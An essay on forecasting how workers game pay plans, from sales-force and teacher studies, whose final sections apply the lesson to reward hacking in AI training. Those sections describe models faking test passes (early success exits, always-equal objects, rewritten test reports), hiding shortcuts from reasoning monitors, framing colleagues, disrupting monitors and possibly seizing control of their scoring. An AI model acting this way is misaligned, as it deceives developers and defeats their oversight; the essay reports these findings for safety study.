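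Misra and Nair (2009), in *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, made their forecast in advance, at a large American contact lens maker whose salespeople visited eye doctors and encouraged them to prescribe its products. Under the old pay plan, described in *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents* (Daljord, Misra and Nair, 2015), each salesperson received a monthly salary and a quarterly commission on sales above a quota and below a cap. The sales count restarted at zero every quarter, and the company could ratchet up the quota of someone who had done well. The cap, an unreachable quota and the ratchet could each lead salespeople to hold back.

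The company could count visits but couldn't observe how hard anyone tried to sell once inside the doctor's office. Misra and Nair had to infer effort from about three years of sales records for 87 salespeople. They worked in four steps:

1. They estimated how the company adjusted quotas after good and bad quarters.
2. For each salesperson, they estimated how monthly sales varied with her quota, her sales so far that quarter and the time left. Demand for lenses is much the same all year, and salespeople could not change prices, so Misra and Nair attributed the regular differences to effort.
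3. They looked for the preferences that would make this pattern of effort her best choice, taking later months into account.
4. They used those preferences to simulate what she would do under other pay plans.

In the third step, a salesperson values a month at

$$\mathrm{E}[W] - r\,\mathrm{Var}[W] - \tfrac12 d e^2 ,$$

where $W$ is her pay, $e$ is her effort, $r$ is how much she dislikes risk and $d$ is how much she dislikes effort.

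A simplified example shows how old records can be enough for a forecast. Suppose a salesperson who doesn't mind risk earns 5% on sales between the quota and the cap. She sells $110,000 in months when she is in that range and $90,000 in months when she has passed the cap, so effort adds $20,000. If $e$ is the sales her effort adds and $de$ is the burden of selling another dollar's worth, she stops when $de = 0.05$, so $d = 0.05/20{,}000$. At a commission of 8%, her effort would add $32,000, and the forecast is $122,000. If the company kept the 5% and only removed the cap, the forecast would be $110,000 every month.

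Suppose the ratchet raises her next quotas when she sells more, so each extra dollar of sales costs her 2 cents in later commission. The extra $20,000 was then her response to a net gain of 3 cents on the dollar, so she must dislike effort less than the first calculation implied. Without the ratchet, a 5% commission would lead her to sell about $123,000, which is about $13,000 more than an analyst who ignored the ratchet would have forecast.

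Misra and Nair recommended a plan with no quota or cap and a shorter commission period. The company introduced a new plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9%, or $0.98 million a month, and Misra and Nair report that both sales and the sales staff's behavior changed as they had predicted. The 9% is a comparison over time, so something else may have contributed, although Misra and Nair regard it as a lower bound because the economy was in recession. The comparison also can't show which part of the old plan did the most harm, because several were removed together. Rigoglioso (2011) reports that the new plan was extremely popular with the sales staff, which may have raised effort for reasons outside the model.

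Misra and Nair also chose a fairly easy forecasting problem. They left out five salespeople with less than two years at the company, who might still have been learning how to respond to the plan. They considered only new plans without a ratchet, because forecasting the response to a ratchet would have required modeling how salespeople expected managers to set quotas. Much of their task was to predict that people would stop gaming the old plan, which is easier than predicting how they would game a complicated new one.

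The right contract also depended on who worked under it. In simulations for 58 of the salespeople, Daljord and his coauthors found that the best single commission rate was about 0.5%, or about 0.9% if the company could let seven of them go. One of the seven was in the top tenth by expected sales but had the least predictable sales in the group, and the company has to pay people to bear the risk of a high commission on unpredictable sales. The company did not test this forecast.

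Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, used a randomized trial in India to build a similar model of teachers' attendance. At 57 of 113 schools, photographs stamped with the date and time recorded whether the teacher had come, and the teacher's salary depended on the number of days attended. An earlier version of the article, *Monitoring Works*, reports absence rates of 21% in these schools and 42% in the rest. Pupils' test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations (SD).

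The camera and the pay rule were introduced together, so either could have raised attendance. Because pay doesn't rise evenly with attendance, the pay rule helps to separate the two effects. Suppose a teacher gets a fixed salary for up to 10 days of attendance a month and $2 more for each day after that. With five days left in the month, a teacher who has come 12 times earns $2 for each remaining day she attends. A teacher who has come only three times can't get past 10, so she earns nothing extra. When the next month begins, both can earn the extra pay again. The camera is there throughout, so if the second teacher stays home until the month ends and then returns, money is the likely reason.

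Duflo and her coauthors found that teachers responded strongly to financial incentives. Their model predicted how teachers would respond to a different bonus rule, which is a harder test than reproducing the behavior used to build it. The researchers then used the model to calculate which pay rules would cost least.

People in both settings had few ways to respond, which helped the models. The lens salespeople could not offer discounts, and the teachers, monitored by camera, had little choice but to come to school or lose pay. Both forecasts also assumed that preferences estimated under one pay rule would stay the same under another. Rust (2014) warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that there may be no preferences that stay strictly the same.

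### When commissions replaced a bonus

A simpler model can predict the direction of a response without estimating anyone's preferences. Kishore, Rao and colleagues used one in *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (2013) to study a drug company in an emerging economy. They persuaded the company to replace its quarterly bonuses with commissions in October 2008, and had records from 458 sales territories for the 18 months before and the 18 months after.

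The old bonus was about 2.5% of a territory's quota. The new plan paid 8.33% of sales above a lower quota, set at first to 70% of what the old one would have been. For a territory with an old quota of $100,000, the two plans compare as follows:

| Sales in the quarter | Old bonus | New commission |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $0 | $833 |
| $100,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $120,000 | $2,500 | $4,167 |

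The new plan pays the same as the old one at the old quota, which is why Kishore and his coauthors call the two equivalent. But it never pays less than the old plan and often pays more, so the switch also made incentive pay more generous. Average incentive pay more than doubled, although it was still only about 1% of revenue.

As in the earlier comparison of bonuses and accelerators, the model predicts that people who have met their quota will delay orders under the bonus and pull them forward under the commission. It also predicts that people far below quota will delay orders under either plan.

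The table shows how sales differed from their usual level, according to how much of the quota a territory had reached with a month to go:

| Share of quota reached | Bonus: last month of the quarter | Bonus: month after | Commission: last month of the quarter | Commission: month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | −34% | +36% | +32% | +5% |
| 67% to 100% | +16% | +3% | +10% | 0% |
| 33% to 67% | +5% | −11% | +5% | 0% |
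| Less than 33% | −27% | +18% | −17% | +8% |

Under the bonus, the first and last rows look like delayed orders, as the model predicts. The third row suggests that salespeople in territories far below the target brought some orders forward. Steenburgh found little sign of this among sellers of office equipment, but Kishore and his coauthors point out that those sales were large and took long negotiations, while a pharmacy's orders were small and easy to reschedule.

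Under the commission, none of the changes in the following month is statistically clear. Territories that had met the quota sold much more in the last month, and their sales did not clearly fall afterward, so their salespeople probably worked harder rather than just changing the timing of orders. The model had wrongly predicted a worse result for the company.

But the commission drew salespeople away from doctors, as someone who understood the job could have predicted. Salespeople visited both pharmacies, which placed orders, and doctors, who could recommend the company's drugs to patients. The company thought doctor visits were important for later sales, but they had no measurable effect on sales in the short run. It could not pay for their results, so it required a minimum of about 7.5 visits a day instead.

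After the change to a commission, doctor visits fell from 10.08 a day to 7.93, and pharmacy visits rose from 4.92 to 6.74. The old plan had protected doctor visits by accident. Once salespeople had earned the bonus, they had no reason to chase more orders that quarter, and they increased their doctor visits from 8.02 a day to 12.98. Under the commission, salespeople who had met the quota cut their doctor visits from 8.50 a day to 6.86. A pay plan that stops rewarding extra sales once the bonus is earned can therefore be useful when the employer also wants work that it can't measure.

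Kishore and his coauthors estimate that sales per person rose by 24% after the switch from a bonus to a commission. The gain was 41.5% at the 10th percentile of productivity and 20% at the 90th. The model predicts a larger gain among weaker sellers, because some who had no hope of the bonus could earn a commission. Only 14% of salespeople had met their quarterly quota under the bonus, compared with 60% under the commission, which came with lower quotas.

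The 24% estimate is uncertain. Average quarterly revenue per person rose by only 10%, and the estimate reaches 24% after adjusting for territory, date, group size and quota. Leaving quota out of the adjustment more than doubles that estimate. All the territories changed plans in the same month, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without the change. The study also does not measure how much the company lost later because salespeople had visited fewer doctors.

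The predictions also came partly after the fact. Kishore and his coauthors had some of the theory in mind when they helped design the new plan, but they describe the model as a way to organize their findings. The model's success is therefore weaker evidence than the success of a forecast written down in advance.

### Shop teams that aimed at accelerators

The standard theory of effort predicts that few people will finish near an accelerator. Kuhn and Yu tested this at 103 small shops belonging to a Chinese menswear company. Each shop had a team of two to seven people, and everyone's commission depended on the team's monthly sales. The target was the shop's sales in the same month of the previous year.

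When a team reached its target, each member received a lump sum equivalent to $18.76, about 3.5% of average monthly pay, and the commission rate rose to 1.5 times the basic rate. The commission rate rose to 1.8 times the basic rate at 130% of the target and to twice the basic rate at 160%, but neither of these levels added a lump sum.

Theory predicts a gap in monthly sales around the point where the commission rate rises. Suppose the rate rises by a fifth once sales reach $20,000, and the burden of effort grows with the square of sales. A team that would sell $18,000 at the lower rate stays there, because reaching the higher rate isn't worth the extra work. A team that would sell $19,000 at the lower rate does better by selling $22,800, because it earns the higher rate on the last $2,800. No team should choose to finish between about $18,200 and $21,800.

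The shop teams did nearly the opposite. Monthly results were 30% more common than a smooth curve would predict in the band starting at the target, and 22% more common in the band starting at 130% of the target. The lump sum can explain the first excess but not the second. The data showed no clear excess at 160%.

Kuhn and Yu then looked at the last day of each month, a team's final chance to reach the next level. Teams that began the day within about three days' usual sales of a level were unusually likely to beat it by less than $100. The evidence was strong at 100% and 130% of the target, and a little weaker at 160%. They found no such pattern at other percentages, where the pay schedule did not change.

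According to the company, reaching these levels brought no extra pay and did not affect promotions or job security. Kuhn and Yu think teams adopted them as shared goals. Pay slips labeled the four ranges of sales "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb", and team leaders often encouraged their colleagues to aim for a level when it was close. Such a goal can help when pay depends on the whole team, because otherwise each member is tempted to leave the work to the others.

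The bunching was stronger in larger teams, which supports the explanation that teams use the levels to coordinate, since larger teams need more coordination. If each person simply valued reaching a level and decided alone how hard to work, the bunching should have been weaker in larger teams, where one person's effort matters less. This is only a partial test, because Kuhn and Yu developed the explanation in response to the failure of the standard prediction. It would take another firm's data to show whether the explanation works as a forecast.

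The teams probably reached the levels mostly through effort rather than gaming, since they could hardly move a customer's purchase from one month to another. The standard theory correctly predicted that a level within reach would raise average sales on the last day. It had also done fairly well with the accelerators in Larkin's study, where software salespeople could choose when to close a deal. But it failed in the shops because it assumed that teams care about reaching a level only for the money attached to it.

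### The same bonus, paid in advance

People may also respond differently to a contract when only the date of payment changes. For *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) worked with a car manufacturer that paid its American dealers monthly bonuses for reaching sales targets. It set separate targets for two groups of models, with a larger bonus for one group. The manufacturer was considering paying the bonuses in advance and taking them back from dealers who missed their targets.

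Behavioral economists had often recommended paying the bonus in advance. People tend to mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount, so a dealer who already has the bonus should work harder to keep it. A dealer who cares only about the total amount should barely respond, unless the early payment relieves a shortage of cash.

The researchers persuaded the manufacturer to run a randomized trial first, covering 294 dealerships and $66 million in bonuses. Over four months, dealers who were paid their bonuses in advance sold an average of 2.31 fewer cars a month than they would have under the usual arrangement. The estimate has a standard error of 1.34, so the 95% range runs from about 4.9 fewer cars to 0.3 more. Prepayment may have had no effect on total sales, but the trial gives little evidence that it substantially raised them.

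Changes in the mix of cars sold suggest that dealers were gaming the bonuses. Sales in the small-bonus group fell. Average sales in the large-bonus group hardly changed, but fewer dealers finished the month just short of that group's target. Some sold more large-bonus cars and passed the target, while others sold fewer, and some evidence suggests they turned to the small-bonus group instead. Dealers seem to have shifted their attention between the groups to protect whichever bonus they thought they could keep, at the expense of other sales.

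A made-up dealer shows how this can happen. She has two bonuses at stake, $60,000 and $20,000, and earns $1,500 on each car. She can divide her attention between the two groups or concentrate on the one with the larger bonus:

| | Divide attention | Concentrate on the larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Cars sold | 50 | 48 |
| Profit on the cars | $75,000 | $72,000 |
| Chance of missing the $60,000 bonus | 40% | 20% |
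| Chance of missing the $20,000 bonus | 40% | 90% |
| Average bonus missed | $32,000 | $30,000 |
| Profit minus missed bonuses | $43,000 | $42,000 |
| Profit minus twice the missed bonuses | $11,000 | $12,000 |

If the manufacturer pays at the end of the month, a missed bonus is a gain she didn't get, and she does slightly better by dividing her attention. If she already has the money and minds losing a dollar twice as much as she enjoys gaining one, she does better by concentrating her attention, and the manufacturer sells two fewer cars.

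Pierce and his coauthors show that prepayment cannot lower average output if producing more is the only way to avoid a loss. If people can also avoid a loss by taking fewer risks or neglecting another task, output may rise or fall. Pierce and his coauthors developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it was not a forecast, but other researchers can test it.

Earlier experiments had also been a poor guide. Pierce and his coauthors cite a 2022 review by Ferraro and Tracy in which prepayment had large positive effects in laboratory studies but almost none, on average, in the field. Small studies and selective publication may have exaggerated the laboratory results. Laboratory tasks also tend to be simple, so participants may have had few ways to game them.

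### Which parts of the forecasts were right

The table scores the model or theory in each study on the four things one might hope to predict from a contract:

| Study | Where on the schedule | Direction | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and Nair | Right: effort depended on distance from the quota | Right | Right, by their account | Few methods available |
| Duflo and colleagues | Right: attendance depended on what another day would pay | Right | Right for a second bonus rule | Few methods available |
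| Kishore and colleagues | Right for the bonus, partly wrong for the commission | Mostly right | No forecast | Right: fewer doctor visits |
| Kuhn and Yu | Right at the lump sum, wrong at the accelerators | Right for average sales | No forecast | Missed the use of levels as goals |
| Pierce and colleagues | Partly right: dealers near a target responded | Probably wrong for total sales | No forecast | Missed the shift between car groups |

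The two studies that predicted amounts first estimated how much the same workforce, or a very similar one, had already responded to money. Someone with only the text of the new contract could not have done this. The other three studies tested general theories, which usually predict only whether a number will go up or down.

The scores for method probably overstate the forecasters' skill. Lens salespeople and camera-monitored teachers had few ways to game their pay, and the drug company already counted visits to doctors and pharmacies, so the researchers knew which substitution to look for. None of these studies tests whether a forecaster could have thought of backdating a stock option or changing a school's lunch menu. Old records are unlikely to help predict such methods, because they contain little about actions that nobody yet had a reason to take.

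An employer who can't forecast the response can try the new contract on part of the workforce. The car manufacturer's trial cost it an estimated $45 million in revenue over four months. By the same imprecise estimate, prepaying every dealer for a year would have cost more than $1 billion. A short trial can miss some gaming, though, because staff may need longer than four months to find the best ways to game a plan, as they apparently did at the Polish bank.

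## What the human cases say about reward-seeking AI

Developers of AI systems have to forecast gaming too. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what a system does, and training strengthens whatever in the system led to high scores. A coding system might earn a point for each program that passes a set of automatic tests. If it finds a way to make the tests report a pass without writing a working program, it gets the point anyway. Researchers call this reward hacking. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares the problem with teaching to the test.

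### Why some researchers would prefer an AI that wants a high score

An AI system may cheat on its tests only to score well on the task in front of it, or it may cheat to look good until developers give it more power, which it would use to pursue some long-term aim. In 2026, writers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued that the first kind of system would be much less dangerous than the second, though they don't consider it safe and would rather developers prevented both.

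The first system should be easier to redirect, just as a salesperson can switch to a new commission plan without retraining. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the system would mainly need to learn what now earns a high score, and could then work out how to get one. A little training might be enough, or even a description of the new scoring rule if developers had been honest about such rules before.

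An AI that seeks only a high current score should also be easier to notice, because it can't wait years for a safe moment to misbehave and has little reason to keep developers from withdrawing it afterward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the system control over its own training in an isolated environment. Such a system should set its score to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive.

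Developers can also easily satisfy a reward-seeking system by giving it a high score, but they can't easily satisfy a system that seeks lasting power. Each copy of a reward-seeking system pursues only its own score, so one copy would readily report another in return for a reward.

### Training a wish for a score, then satisfying it

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes creating this wish on purpose. A spillway safely releases excess water from a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model that it may come to want a high score on its current task, and that acting on this wish is acceptable in training. If the model then exploits flawed scoring, training should strengthen this fairly harmless wish instead of a more dangerous one, such as a wish for power.

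Once the model is in use, developers would tell it that it gets full marks whatever it does. It would then gain nothing by cheating, so its behavior would depend on its other motives, such as wanting to help the user. This works only if the model believes what developers tell it about scores, cares only about the current task and ignores scores that outsiders offer. The proposal compares the model's wish for high scores to hunger, because employees who have eaten can concentrate on their work.

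The drug company's salespeople in the last section were in a similar position. Once they had earned their quarterly bonus, they made more of the doctor visits that it did not reward, but they also seem to have delayed orders until the next quarter so that the orders would count toward the next bonus. A model that cared about its score on future tasks might hold back work in the same way.

The proposal also depends on the model doing a fair amount of good work without further reward, as Holmström and Milgrom assumed people on a fixed wage would. If training has left the model with no motive except to get a score, satisfying that motive gives it no reason to do good work. Redwood Research regards this as an important uncertainty.

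Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests finding out how much a system needs by looking for a reward that it likes about as much as a 99% chance of the best reward developers could easily give it. Suppose the system values that best reward at 1 and getting caught breaking the rules at 0, so the promised reward is worth 0.99 to it. If it believes with probability $c$ that developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth $0.99c$, and it should break the rules only if its chance of getting away with it is higher than that. The threshold is 99% if the system trusts developers completely, but 49.5% if it thinks they are as likely to break their promise as to keep it. Employers have the same difficulty being believed when they promise not to raise a target after a good year.

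The same essay describes an informal trial with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The writer offered to donate $50 to charity if Claude answered a history question, plus $5 if the answer was good. The alternative offer was a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing Claude wanted most. Claude generally denied having the kind of preferences the writer was looking for. The denials may have been accurate, or Claude may have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad.

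*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports some early evidence that the proposed method can reduce cheating after deployment, even when training has rewarded cheating.

### Poor work, changing motives and outside offers

Redwood Research warns that with a system that optimizes only for its score, "you get exactly what you measure". This is almost the same as Gibbons's summary of Kerr, and it is another case of the multitask problem. Researchers can run an experiment to see whether a change makes AI more capable, but it is much harder to check whether a plan for making AI safe is any good. Such a system would therefore do worse work on safety than on capabilities, and developers might not find out until they had relied on it.

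Giving a model the score it wants is supposed to solve this problem, but it could make the model put in less effort. A model that used to keep trying after its program had failed the tests ten times might give up earlier. It could also let a worse motive guide the model's behavior. Redwood Research gives the example of a system whose unwanted motives are 90% a wish for something easy to provide and 10% a dangerous ambition. Once the wish is satisfied, the ambition is most of what remains, although the system would still have a reason to avoid getting caught, because it could lose its reward.

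Motives may also change while the system is in use. One copy might develop a larger aim, perhaps because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass the aim on to other copies through shared notes or memory. A copy might also hide a mistake and then have to hide the cover-up. Something like this happened in Atlanta, where falsified results raised the next year's targets and pushed staff into more cheating.

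A system that is easy for developers to satisfy is also easy for others to bribe. An outsider, or another AI system, could promise it a high score for helping to take control away from the developers. A very capable system might have reason to take control even without such an offer. If it could seize control of its own scoring and keep people from interfering, it might secure a high score more reliably than by depending on people to keep giving it one.

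Developers might also lose their ability to notice the problem if they train a system to stop failing honest tests. The system may learn not to believe that the tests are honest, or it may come to care about staying in use and hide its motives. Under competitive pressure, developers might take that risk rather than stop. Redwood Research therefore presents the spillway as a backup. Developers who are confident they can train a system with the right motives may be better off without it.

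### How an AI system differs from an employee

Employees can usually read their contracts, though many miss what matters, as most of the warehouse workers did. An AI system often has to infer the scoring rule from its training and the task. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as this kind of training went on. A forecast has to start from what the system believes about the rule, and that belief may be wrong. When people use the system after training, there may be no score. Redwood Research accepts that it is unclear what a score-seeking system would then do, though it might act as if it were still in training.

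An AI system may also have more ways to respond than the people in the last section's best forecasts, who had few. A coding system can do almost anything a program can. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses. A model could end its program early with a code that means success, create an object that tests as equal to any answer, or rewrite the test report. Someone who knew only that the model scored a point for passing the tests could have predicted that it might fake a pass, but they might not have thought of these methods, just as economists did not think of backdating.

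Fear of dismissal restrains some employees and drives others to cheat. In the earlier model of falsification, neither effect applies to a system that cares only about its current score, because it puts no value on keeping its job. It would not cheat out of fear, as many people in Atlanta said they had. But the threat of being withdrawn from use would not deter it either, so little except a reluctance to lie would hold it back.

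People in the die-roll experiments were often reluctant to cheat. Training can give an AI system a similar reluctance, but we can't infer how much from experiments on people. Reluctance also varies between employees, so an employer may have a few who cheat, but a developer whose model is willing to cheat has that problem in every copy.

AI systems may also find weaknesses faster than people do. The Polish bank's managers seem to have become better at gaming their bonus over about a year. Training gives a model many attempts at similar tasks and reinforces any trick that works, so a model can come to rely on a trick it found by chance. But in one of the setups that Golechha and colleagues used, two of the four models never learned to cheat. Developers have an advantage over employers because they can train the same starting model under several scoring rules and compare the results before release.

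### Cheating on tests and misbehaving elsewhere

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on its coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Someone who knew only the scoring rule would not have predicted this, because the rule rewarded faking a pass on the coding tasks and offered nothing for doing harm elsewhere.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Their models came from two families, Olmo and GPT-OSS. In one setup, they first trained the models on invented articles about the three weaknesses. During the coding tasks, the prompt then described the weaknesses and told the models not to use them. All the models learned to cheat anyway. The table shows how often some of them misbehaved on two of the later tests, which checked whether a model would frame a colleague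 or disrupt a monitoring system:

| Model | Framed a colleague | Disrupted a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 44% | 2% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 71% | 3% |
| Olmo 32B | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 14% |

The scoring rule was the same in every row, but these three models got significantly worse on a combined measure of misbehavior, while a larger GPT-OSS model got significantly better. In two of the four models, reading the invented articles alone increased misbehavior before any reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not found. So the wider misbehavior depended on the starting model and what it had read, as well as on the reward for cheating.

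This resembles the earlier finding that people on the same contract behave differently. But a pay contract mostly changes what people have to gain, while reinforcement learning changes the AI system itself. Learning to cheat on a test can therefore also change how the system behaves when it has nothing to gain. A teacher, by contrast, may alter answer sheets to reach a target and still be honest with her friends. People who cheat in die-roll experiments are more likely to cheat elsewhere, but they may have been less honest to begin with.

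If such training teaches models that they are the kind of system that breaks rules, permission to cheat might prevent the damage. In "inoculation prompting", developers tell a model during training that it may exploit the tests, so that cheating counts as following instructions. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's models still became somewhat misaligned under this method. The spillway is meant as a second defense that changes, before the training starts, what the model associates with cheating.

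### Penalizing what a model writes about its cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to look for cheating. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected this reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

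*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning and was not part of any released model. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed about as frequent as before.

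If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in words about cheating would then greatly exaggerate the decline in open cheating.

Someone who read the scoring rule could have predicted this result. If an employer fined salespeople for writing in emails that they had delayed an order, it would soon see fewer such emails but would have no reason to expect fewer delays. To make the prediction, though, the reader would have needed to know that the penalty affected the reasoning, which Google had not intended. Wang and Huang point out that developers can inspect the scoring program, but in this case Google was wrong about what it was rewarding.

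The result also weakens the argument that reward-seeking is easy to notice. Models can hide cheating even when nobody penalizes them for mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues found that models more often cheated while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly when training penalized them for moving too far from their original behavior.

### Systems that may not want reward at all

The comparison with employees assumes that an AI system wants its score. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects that people want money before anyone offers them a bonus, while an AI system does not start out wanting reward. Reward is a number that the training process uses to change the system. A system can learn to do things that score well without wanting the score, much as someone can keep a habit formed by a childhood reward after they stop wanting the reward.

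Redwood Research makes a related point, that quite different motives can produce almost the same high-scoring behavior in training. Suppose three models have all learned to end a program early when they can't pass the tests. They could react differently when developers promise them full marks whatever they do:

| Why the model cheated in training | Likely response to guaranteed full marks |
|---|---|
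| It wanted a high score | It stops cheating, and its other motives decide how well it works |
| It had learned a habit of ending the program when tests fail | It goes on ending the program early |
| It wanted developers to keep it so that it could pursue a long-term aim | It does whatever best serves that aim |

Redwood's arguments for preferring a reward-seeker apply only to the model in the first row. Developers would waste their promise if they treated the second model as a reward-seeker, and they could be in serious danger if they trusted the third.

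Some current models seem to take their scoring into account. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reasoned explicitly about what the program or person grading them would reward. OpenAI calls a system reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to protect some other aim, so it doesn't separate the first row from the third.

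To forecast which kind of model will emerge, researchers need to know what training strengthens as well as what it rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. This is closer to what Misra and Nair did with the lens company's sales records than to reading a contract. But researchers studying an AI system also have to find out what goals it pursues, whereas Misra and Nair could assume that the salespeople wanted money and only had to estimate how hard they would work for it.
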